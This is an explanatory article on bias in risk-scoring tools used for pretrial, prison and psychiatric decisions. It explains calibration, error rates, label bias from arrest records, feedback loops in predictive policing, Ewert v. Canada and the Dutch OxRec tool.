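# Bias in AI evaluators used for legal and psychiatric judgements

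## What an AI evaluator does in court and on a psychiatric ward

An AI evaluator is software that scores or judges a person for a legal or psychiatric decision. Courts use these scores when deciding whom to release before trial, prisons when assigning security levels, and psychiatric hospitals when deciding which patients to watch most closely. An evaluator can be anything from a checklist that a clerk could add up on paper to a language model that reads a case file. Most evaluators now in use are risk-assessment tools, which estimate the chance of a future event such as a rearrest or an assault. Critics have long argued that these tools treat some groups worse than others.

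Risk assessment tools are now in routine use. Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, report that juvenile probation services in all 50 US states use one, and cite a count of more than 400 tools for assessing violence risk alone. In England and Wales, the prison and probation services have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since 2001. Figures in Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* show 9,420 OASys assessments in one week in January.

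### A defendant

Police arrest Daniel, an invented 24-year-old defendant, for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious crime), and he missed a court date last year. If his county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an official scores him before he sees a judge. The nine inputs cover his age, the current charge and his court record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) contains points tables complete enough for anyone to repeat the calculation.

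The PSA covers three events. Daniel gets 4 points for missing court (1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date), which convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. He gets 5 points for a new arrest (3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date), which also convert to a 4. He gets 2 points for a new violent arrest, below the 4 needed for the "violence flag".

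A grid then turns the two scores into a recommendation. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a 4 on both scores puts Daniel at Risk Level 4 out of 5, which means release under intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. Without the pending charge, which no court has yet tested, his score for a new arrest would fall from 4 to 2 and he would be at Level 2, with one initial meeting and one call a month.

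Local officials draw up the grid, so treatment for the same scores can vary by county. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, leaves detention out of the grid because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it, but New Orleans sends people at Level 5 to a detention hearing. The guide also warns that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. Many counties therefore tell judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges whatever the score.

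The judge makes the final decision. She can consider the seriousness of the charge, what the prosecutor and the defence tell her, and whether Daniel has a job and somewhere to live. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Some systems don't allow overrides. ProPublica reports that prisoners in Louisiana must be rated low risk by a computerised score to be considered for parole, and that no other state uses such a score as an automatic bar.

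### A patient

Maria, an invented patient, is on the third day of an involuntary stay. Each day a nurse fills in the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), which assesses her risk of aggression over the next 24 hours only. It has seven items: irritability, impulsivity, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, anger when staff deny a request, negative attitudes, and verbal threats. Each item scores 1 if present and 0 if absent. The nurse marks the first three items and anger at denied requests as present, so Maria scores 4.

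Whether Maria's score of 4 counts as high risk depends on how the scale is divided. *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,819 patients at a large Toronto hospital and compared two divisions. The standard one classes scores of 4 to 7 as high risk. The paper's alternative, which aims at fewer false alarms, starts high risk at 6, which puts Maria at medium risk. Even the standard bands vary from place to place, since a score of 1 is low risk in Toronto but moderate risk on a Finnish ward that used the same seven items.

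The term "high risk" also makes violence sound more likely than it is. In Toronto, a first violent incident followed within a day of 3.6% of high scores (4 to 7), compared with 0.3% of low scores (0 or 1). Patients with high scores are far more likely to become violent than those with low scores, but on any given day almost none of them do, even though the hospital counted verbal aggression as violence.

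Staff decide how to respond to a high score. Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score*, checked the Finnish ward's files for the day after each of 217 high scores. Staff responded to 198 of them, most often with as-needed medication by mouth (134 times), seclusion (63 times) or a focused talk with a nurse (43 times). A ticked box can therefore contribute to a patient being medicated or secluded. Only a mixed group of other measures, including walks, daily activities and visits from relatives, was associated with a lower score the next day. Staff may have secluded the patients who were getting worse anyway, so this is weak evidence against seclusion.

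### What is in use and what is on trial

The PSA and the DASA are checklists in which each item has a preset value, a small whole number of points, and the user adds up the points. Some tools instead use what Lawson and colleagues call structured professional judgement, in which a trained evaluator works through a fixed list of risk factors and then uses discretion to decide the risk level rather than adding up points.

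A regression formula replaces the round numbers with weights that a computer fits to old cases. The usual form is logistic regression, in which the predicted chance of the event is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is a fact about the person, each b is the weight for that fact, a is a starting level, and the outer part converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Developers choose the weights that make the scores best match the outcome label, which is the recorded event they want to predict, such as rearrest within two years. Pamela Ugwudike lists age and criminal history as typical inputs, along with housing, employment, family relationships, and alcohol and drug misuse. Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) use this method for TIGER, the state's scoring system. LSU says they fit the formula on nine tenths of the records, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat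 until they have tested it on every tenth (ten-fold cross-validation).

More flexible machine-learning models drop the assumption that a fact always carries the same weight. A random forest, for instance, averages many decision trees, so a missed court date can count more for a young defendant than for an old one. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of US tools and found random forests and similar models mainly in experiments on past court data. Logistic regression was the most common method. None of the studies reported deep learning, the many-layered networks behind today's language models, in courtroom risk assessment.

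The label "AI" is a poor guide to what an evaluator does, because computer scientists also count logistic regression as machine learning. For example, Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state would start testing a new security classification for prisoners on 1 December 2026, with software from the nonprofit Recidiviz. Officials do not call the tool AI in their announcement, although Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI. They expect the tool to predict violence about 30% more accurately but have not explained how they got that figure.

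Language models have a less direct role in decisions. Atkinson and Casagrande find that courts use them to transcribe and summarise, not to judge risk. In psychiatry, Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) describes PhippsBot, an assistant still in development that gathers information for the doctor and, according to the psychiatrist Jacob Taylor, makes no decisions. Researchers have also given language models invented cases to see how they would diagnose or sentence. Machine-learning models for assessing the risk of violence on wards are also mostly confined to research. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications in psychiatric violence risk*, the plan for a review of that field, describes growing interest rather than settled practice.

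### Reading the errors off a table

Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 defendants one of four scores, the court releases them all, and two years later somebody checks who was rearrested. The last two columns split the defendants into two groups of 500.

| Predicted risk | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested | In group A | In group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 | 100 | 300 |
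| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | 150 | 150 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 150 | 50 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 500 | 500 |

The base rate is the share of people in whom the event occurs, here 250 in 1,000, or 25%. The tool is well calibrated, meaning that predicted and observed rates agree. For example, of the 200 people with a score of 40%, 80 were rearrested. A tool that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. Where the PSA's developers built and tested it, people with the lowest score on both scales had a success rate of about 90%, but according to the guide, new counties will not know their own rate until they have analysed their own cases.

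A cut-off is the score above which a person counts as high risk. With a cut-off of 30%, 300 people are high risk, half of whom were rearrested. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who were rated high risk, here 150 of 750, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people rearrested who were rated low risk, here 100 of 250, or 40%. Raising the cut-off to 50% on the same tool lowers the false positive rate to 4% but raises the false negative rate to 72%, so somebody has to choose between the two kinds of mistake.

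The AUC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC in the table is about 0.75.

Moscovici and colleagues found 0.73 for the DASA, nearly the same as in the invented example, but under 4% of the real high-risk group had the event, compared with half of the invented one. The base rates explain the gap. A first violent incident followed only 634 of the hospital's 88,124 daily scores, or 0.7%, and when an event is that rare, even a decent ranking produces mostly false alarms. With high risk starting at 4, the same counts give a false positive rate of about 7% and a false negative rate of about 61%. Some of the false positives occur because the tool works: staff medicate or calm a patient with a high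 score, which prevents the incident.

### Four meanings of bias

People who accuse a tool of bias, and people who defend it, are often talking about different things.

One meaning of bias is that the same score stands for different risks in different groups. Lawson and colleagues call this test bias. If the rearrest rate in every row of the table is the same for groups A and B, a score that means a 40% risk for one group means a 40% risk for the other, and there is no test bias.

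Although the scores are perfectly calibrated, the error rates differ between the groups. With the cut-off for high risk at 30%, the false positive rate is 36% in group A (120 of the 330 people who were not rearrested) and 7% in group B (30 of 420). Among people who are not rearrested, members of group A are therefore about five times as likely as members of group B to count as high risk. The false negative rate is higher in group B, at 75% compared with 24% in group A.

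A tool can also have the same error rates in two groups while its "high risk" label is correct more often in one of them. Suppose 50 of 100 people in the first group are rearrested and 20 of 100 in the second, and the tool has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both. In the first group it labels 50 people high risk, and 40 of them (80%) are rearrested. In the second it labels 32 people high risk, and 16 of them (50%) are rearrested.

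Whether a tool has unequal consequences depends on how people use its scores and how they made decisions before they had them. Lawson and colleagues call such consequences disparate impact, and insist on comparing them with those of decisions made without the tool. Suppose judges used to detain 300 members of group A and 50 of group B, and now detain exactly the people above the tool's cut-off, who number 250 and 50. The tool has narrowed the gap even though its error rates are very unequal. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* makes the opposite point, that a perfectly fair tool can do harm if judges use it selectively to justify harsh treatment of one community.

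Under the remaining meaning, which is causal, a tool is biased when a person's score would change if they belonged to another group and everything else stayed the same. If the tool in the table uses only convictions and missed court dates, it is not biased in this sense, however much its error rates differ between groups. Group membership can still affect the score through the record, for instance where police stop one group more often, and a test that changes only the stated group will miss this effect.

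A risk score can be better calibrated when sex has a causal effect on it. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk. Adding sex to the inputs corrects this. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in 2016, when a defendant objected to the use of gender in COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.

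A difference in average scores is not enough to answer any of these questions. It may come from a real difference in behaviour or, as Lawson and colleagues note, from a difference in how likely people are to be caught.

Bias enters a tool in three ways. Developers fit the tool to records written by police, courts or clinicians, so it picks up bias when those people have watched or treated groups unequally. Developers also introduce bias when they choose which event to predict, which facts to use and whose cases to learn from. Finally, the institution that adopts the tool sets the cut-off and decides what follows from each result. These choices determine how many mistakes of each kind the institution will tolerate and who bears them.

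## How records of arrests and illness skew what a system learns

Courts want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes. Most developers instead use rearrest as the outcome label, because police record the people they arrest. Rearrest is a misleading proxy for reoffending if police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others.

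Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 300 (30%) in each group commit one new offence within two years. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The records contain 120 rearrests in the first group (12%) and 180 in the second (18%). A model that fits these records perfectly will score the second group 1.5 times as high on average, although both groups reoffend equally often.

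The usual checks will not expose the problem, because the scores are perfectly calibrated to rearrest: the model predicts 12% and 18%, and police rearrest 12% and 18%. Only a comparison with actual offending would show that the model understates the risk by 18 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes COMPAS as unbiased for rearrest but biased for reoffending.

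Researchers cannot work out true reoffending rates from arrest records alone, because the recorded rate is the share of people who reoffend multiplied by the share of reoffenders whom police catch. Recorded rates of 12% and 18% could mean that two groups reoffended at the same rate but police caught a larger share of reoffenders in the second. They could also mean that police caught half of the reoffenders in both groups and the true rates were 24% and 36%. To tell these two situations apart, researchers need evidence from outside the police, such as surveys of victims or surveys in which people report their own offences.

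Unequal policing affects a rearrest tool's inputs as well as the outcome it predicts. If police make arrests for 40% of offences in one group and 60% in another, someone who has committed five offences will have two past arrests on average in the first group and three in the second. Yet according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), evaluators often call such a tool objective because it gives the same score to two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record.

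### Mayson's argument about prediction

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that prediction itself is the source of the inequality, because predicting means assuming that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people, whether it comes from a formula based on recorded data or a judge's intuition based on remembered cases. She compares both methods to mirrors of the same history, with the formula giving the sharper reflection.

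Arrest records in the United States differ greatly by race. Mayson calculates that in 2017 the arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the white rate for every type of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times as high.

Mayson separates two explanations for racial gaps in arrest rates because they call for different responses. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the data are distorted, and developers should predict some other event, or make no prediction if every available event is distorted. But if one group does commit a certain crime more often, which she attributes to segregation and poverty rather than to any innate tendency, an accurate tool will reflect that. Forcing the scores to be equal would then make the tool miss more crimes by members of that group, and since most crime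 happens within racial groups, the victims would mostly belong to it too.

People often cannot tell which explanation applies. Mayson accepts this, so she opposes simply adjusting the data, because a developer who "corrects" it without knowing the true offending rates is guessing. She also accepts that the doubt may never go away, but points out that it applies equally to a judge's predictions.

This is a good answer to people who would scrap the formulas and let judges predict instead. She is less convincing when she says there is every reason to expect as much racial inequality from judges as from formulas, because she does not measure it. One of her own examples suggests judges could do better. As a public defender in New Orleans, she took three past arrests as a bad sign in a white man, because police there hardly ever arrested white men. In a Black man, she took them to mean only that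 he had been living in New Orleans. A formula that ignores race cannot make that allowance, while a person who knows the city can, though judges may not do so in practice.

### Are arrests for violence a fairer measure?

How much arrest records distort the picture of who commits crimes depends on the offence. The evidence of distortion is strongest for drugs. Mayson notes that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look.

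Many researchers prefer to predict arrests for violent crime because it usually has a victim. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the case for this choice before criticising it. When victims describe their attackers in surveys, the racial mix is roughly the same as among people arrested. Several earlier studies found that police were, if anything, less likely to make an arrest when a violent offender was Black. Officers also have less freedom to overlook a serious assault than marijuana possession.

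The researchers then looked at about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or white. The table shows how often the police made an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
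| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

This gap is the reverse of the one for drugs, so a tool trained on these arrests would tend to understate the risk from Black offenders compared with white ones.

Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders in Tennessee comes from where they live. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so police seem less likely to arrest Black offenders across the state. A tool trained on statewide records would underestimate the risk that people in Memphis will reoffend.

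Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons for low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. In either case, the lower scores for some Black offenders would be a by-product of poor protection for Black victims.

These figures cover only crimes that the police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The data also count most Hispanic people as white. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between the offender's race and the chance of arrest became small for most offences, and its direction changed with the set of crimes they included. The study therefore undermines the assumption that violent arrests are a representative sample of violent crime, but it does not establish that police favour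 Black offenders. The type of crime also skews the sample. Police make an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded rapes, so a tool will rate a likely rapist as safer than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault.

On this evidence, a tool is less likely to exaggerate the risk from Black defendants if its outcome label is violent arrests rather than drug arrests or "any arrest". But violent arrests are rare, which makes them hard to predict. Mayson reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tried to predict future violence and concluded that it could not do so accurately enough to give judges the scores.

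A system can also be trained on convictions instead of arrests. Huda (2025), in *Digitalizing Discrimination*, considers convictions more accurate because they require proof of guilt, but cites an evaluation of OASys, a tool that predicts reconviction, which found that the tool's accuracy still differed by race. This is unsurprising, because courts can convict only the people whom police bring to them.

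### Diagnoses, incident reports and police admissions

Medical records have similar gaps. A model that predicts illness usually learns from past diagnoses, and someone who never saw a doctor has none. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) traces underdiagnosis in medical data to substandard care and to barriers that keep vulnerable people from getting care.

Psychiatric diagnoses can overstate illness in a group as well as understate it. Clinicians in the United States and Britain diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in white ones, and researchers disagree about how much of this gap reflects illness and how much reflects the way clinicians interpret symptoms. Suppose that 10% of the patients in each of two groups have schizophrenia, but clinicians diagnose it in 8% of one group and 14% of the other. A model trained on these diagnoses will reproduce the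 gap, and it will score better for doing so if its developers test it against diagnoses by the same clinicians. No blood test can confirm schizophrenia, so the nearest thing to an independent check is a second assessment by a clinician who does not know the patient's ethnicity.

Predictions of violence on wards rely on what staff write down. Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, trained a model on psychiatrists' and nurses' notes from about 3,200 admissions to a hospital in Utrecht. The model used notes from the four weeks before admission and the first day on the ward to predict whether a violent incident would follow within four weeks. An admission counted as violent if staff had filed an incident report, which those involved had to complete after any violence or threat, including a verbal threat.

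The same staff supplied both the inputs and the outcome label. If nurses are quicker to take a raised voice as a threat from a patient of a certain ethnicity, they may describe that patient as "threatening" in the notes and later file an incident report. The model would then seem more accurate because of the bias. Nobody can check for this in the Dutch data, which included each patient's sex, year of birth and diagnosis but not ethnicity.

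The way a patient came to the hospital can also influence the score. In Utrecht, one of the terms most strongly linked to later violence was "ibs", the Dutch abbreviation for an emergency compulsory admission, which the paper translates as "arrest". "Status voluntary" was linked to less violence. Both links were weak, and they may be sensible, since people whom the authorities bring in by force are often very agitated. But in England, for example, Black people are more likely than white people to enter psychiatric care through the police. Where this happens, a model that uses the route of admission makes police decisions part of a clinical score.

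### Outcomes that nobody observes

Courts can find out whether a defendant would reoffend only by releasing him. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that developers therefore know the outcomes only for people who were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Judges' release decisions can distort a score even if every arrest is fair. Take two counties with 100 defendants each, all with identical criminal records. In each county, 40 defendants would commit an offence and be caught if released. The judge in the first county asks about family and work, and based on the answers detains 50 people, including 30 of those 40. Of the 50 she releases, 10 reoffend, which is 20%. The judge in the second county releases everybody, and 40% reoffend.

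A tool that uses only criminal records will rate defendants in the first county half as risky as those in the second, though both groups are equally risky. If the first county relies on the tool and releases everyone, its rearrest rate will double to 40%.

Selective labels do not always harm the group that courts treat more harshly. If judges release only the safest members of a group, the group will look safer in the records than it is. If judges detain people out of prejudice unrelated to risk, the records of those released will reflect the group's risk about accurately, but the tool will have fewer cases to learn from. Developers cannot tell which has happened unless they know how judges chose whom to release.

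When a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can compare the defendants of lenient and strict judges to learn about people whom a strict judge would have detained. They cannot use this method to learn about people whom every judge would detain.

Hospital records don't show what a patient would have done without treatment. A model trained on records from days when medication prevented an assault may learn that such patients are safe.

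### Feedback loops

Predictions can also change the data that developers use later. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software chooses where officers patrol. The software scores places rather than people, but the resulting arrests go into the criminal records that courts later score. For Daniel, the defendant in the earlier example, one pending charge made the difference between Level 2 and Level 4.

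Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea in 2016 by running drug-crime records from Oakland, California, through the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program. Lum explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016) that the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Estimates based on health surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more widely across the city. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the algorithm directed police to those neighbourhoods even more.

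Ensign and colleagues proved mathematically why this happens. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds a ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it stands for. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of that colour. The two colours then grow, on average, in the ratio

n_A λ_A : n_B λ_B,

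where n is the number of balls an area already has and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit. To learn the true crime rates, the urn would need to grow in the ratio λ_A : λ_B. The extra n means that an area gets more new records simply because it has more old ones.

If the two areas have equal crime, the urn settles on an arbitrary split that depends on the starting records and on luck in the early days. If crime is even slightly unequal, such as a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends all his time in the area with more crime. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, the survey estimates imply that 57% of patrols should go to the first, but the model eventually sends 100% there.

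Calls from the public weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. According to the paper, these calls can make the error small but cannot remove it entirely. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives area A 46.4% of the patrols in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 47.6%. This calculation assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences that police discover for themselves, such as drug possession.

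Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police would discard 90% of the incidents they discover there before updating the software, and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations, this brought the predictions back to roughly the true rates. The correction would not help if officers in one area arrest people for behaviour that officers elsewhere ignore.

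In its defence, PredPol told Mic that it does not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that leaving out drug crime does not make the remaining data representative, because residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods.

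*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the one field experiment on the question, which ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst, with one of the two picked at random. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Black, Latino and white people each made up about the same share of arrests on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime.

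The trial is good evidence that this algorithm, with these crimes, did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop PredPol's method, though random assignment makes it harder for that interest to affect the result. The trial does not show that the arrests were fair to begin with, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It also switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so it was poorly suited to detecting a loop that builds up over months. The researchers say that pessimism may be warranted if police use such software for arrests or for offences where officers have more discretion.

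A feedback loop can also form within one person's record. *Compounding Injustice* (O'Brien, 2021) describes the case of Terrence Wilkerson, whom New York police arrested in 2000, when he was 19, for a robbery he did not commit. The court judged him likely to miss his hearings and set bail he could not pay. After ten months in the Rikers Island jail, he accepted a plea deal. Police arrested him 17 years later for another robbery he had not committed, and an algorithm counted the earlier conviction against him. His bail was $25,000 until a judge reduced it, and he was eventually acquitted. O'Brien argues that such errors build up from one assessment to the next, but concedes there is little empirical research on how much.

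### Small groups and new places

A model can also misjudge people who are rare in its data. Developers fit a formula to reduce the total error, so the pattern among the majority largely determines the weights. Suppose a missed court date raises the risk of rearrest by 20 percentage points for 95% of defendants but has no effect for the other 5%, who mostly miss court because they live far away. If missed dates are equally common in both groups, a formula with a single weight will add about 19 points for everyone who misses one, which is about 1 point too low for the majority and 19 points too high for the minority.

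Errors are hard to notice when a group has few cases in the data. If 10 of 50 people in a group reoffend, the observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. With 950 people and the same observed rate, the range would be about 17% to 23%. Mayson cites research in which COMPAS was less accurate for Hispanic defendants than for white ones, possibly because the data included fewer Hispanic defendants. Developers can collect more cases from the smaller group, give its cases more weight or fit a separate formula for it, but a separate formula would be based on very few cases.

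The problem grows when an institution adopts a tool from elsewhere. According to the Government of Canada's *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment*, this assumes that the people being scored do not differ, in ways that affect risk, from the people on whom researchers built and tested the tool.

Menger and colleagues tested that assumption by training a second model at a hospital in Rotterdam and trying each model at the other's hospital. In Utrecht, the local model had an AUC of 0.80 and the Rotterdam model had 0.72. In Rotterdam, the local model had an AUC of 0.76 and the Utrecht model had 0.64. Of the 247 Rotterdam admissions in which a patient became violent, the local model flagged 83 and the Utrecht model flagged 33.

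The two hospitals are in the same country, and the researchers defined violence identically in both. But the Rotterdam patients were 12 years older on average and more often had problems with drugs or alcohol. The words that best predicted violence also differed between the hospitals. Dutch probation officers use OxRec, a tool built on Swedish data.

### Ewert v. Canada

Canada's Supreme Court has considered what an institution must do when it does not know whether its tools work for a minority. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences, for murder and attempted murder, and had spent over 30 years in federal prisons. The Correctional Service of Canada assessed him with five tools that measure psychopathy or the risk of reoffending, including the Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Matychuk's *Eighteen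 Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* reports that the results of such assessments can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted leave.

Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research had shown them to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. He first complained in 2000. According to Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada*, the prison service admitted there were concerns and said it would seek an independent opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed the complaint and promised to review its tools. Two courts relied on the promised review in dismissing his first case, but it later emerged that the service had never completed the research.

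Ewert sued again and won at trial in 2015, then lost on appeal. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges ruled that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority decided that test results count as information. The service had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased and could have researched this, but it kept using them without doing so.

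The court did not find that the tools were biased. Ewert had also claimed that they violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality, but all nine judges rejected those claims. The trial judge had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment as a result. Nor had Ewert shown that the tools were so unreliable for Indigenous people that using them served no rational purpose. He needed research to prove discrimination, but the service had not done it. The majority avoided this problem by enforcing the service's duty to check, which does not require a prisoner to prove that the result was wrong.

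The two dissenting judges thought that the statute covers only facts such as age and criminal record, and that the service must record a test score correctly but need not find out whether the test is valid. They said that Ewert should have challenged the individual decisions that relied on the scores. The majority granted only a declaration that the service had broken the law. The court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), notes that Ewert would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision.

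Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, written in response to the ruling, concludes that there is now enough evidence to use Static-99R, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, with Indigenous people, but not enough for the related Static-2002R. The Government of British Columbia reports that its own tool predicts reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people.

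Correctional Service of Canada's own research has mostly been on a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a prisoner's first security level and was not among the five tools that Ewert challenged. *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) describes studies, supervised by outside academics, which found that the scale has predictive validity for Indigenous men and women. This does not show that the scores are accurate, because a tool can correctly rank Indigenous prisoners from lowest to highest risk and still score all of them too high.

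Validation studies also depend on recorded outcomes, so they share the weaknesses of those records. The service is now comparing another set of risk ratings with how often officials revoke prisoners' conditional release. If parole officers watch Indigenous people more closely, they will find more reasons to send them back to prison, and the study will count each return as a correct prediction.

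## How developers' choices change a score: the Dutch OxRec tool

A score can be wrong even when the records are accurate, because developers can design the formula badly and programmers can make mistakes when they copy it into an institution's software. Outsiders can seldom check either step. OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) is an exception, because its developers published the formula and a government inspectorate read the code.

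The three Dutch probation organisations, which advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, adopted OxRec in 2018. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. The Dutch Justice Inspectorate examined the tool in 2025. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), its report, concludes that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly. The Inspectorate also found OxRec estimates in 97 published court rulings.

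### From 13 answers to a percentage

A probation officer answers 13 questions. Seven cover the person's sex, age, marital status, education, employment, income and neighbourhood. Three cover whether the current offence is violent, whether the person has an earlier conviction for violence, and how long they have spent in detention. The last three cover alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

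Each answer has a weight. In the score for violent reoffending, for instance, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman takes off 1.364. The software adds up the weights and converts the total into a chance of reoffending within two years:

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × total)

S is the share of people with a total of zero who are expected not to reoffend, and k strengthens or weakens all the weights at once. The values below are for general reoffending (any new offence). They come from *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own test of OxRec on Dutch data.

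| Version | S | k | Risk when the total is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish original | 0.2857 | 1 | 71.4% |
| Dutch, detained | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| Dutch, not detained | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |

A risk of general reoffending below 30% counts as low, and 50% or more counts as high. For violent reoffending, medium starts at 10% and high at 30%. The same officers use Static-99R for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, where "high" starts at 19.6%. They see only the category from Static-99R, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same in both tools.

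### Swedish weights for Dutch suspects

The weights come from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation officers apply them to prisoners, convicted people who were never detained, and suspects who have not been convicted.

Before adopting the tool, the probation service asked the developers to test it in the Netherlands. Fazel and colleagues used records on 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 others who had a probation assessment after a conviction. The original formula greatly overestimated their risk. Within two years, 59% of the Swedish prisoners had reoffended, compared with 44% of the Dutch prisoners and 28% of the Dutch people outside prison.

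The developers corrected this by recalibrating the formula, choosing a new S and k for each Dutch group. They did not change the weights themselves, so drug misuse still counts for as much relative to unemployment as it did in Sweden. They considered new weights unnecessary because the predicted number of reoffenders now matched the observed number. That is a weak reason, since the totals can match even if one weight is too high and another too low. Recalibration also can't improve the ranking of people within a group, because k scales every weight equally.

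OxRec ranked prisoners by risk less accurately in the Netherlands than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75. Half of the Dutch prisoners who reoffended scored below the 50% cut-off for high general risk, and 40% of the prisoners above it did not reoffend.

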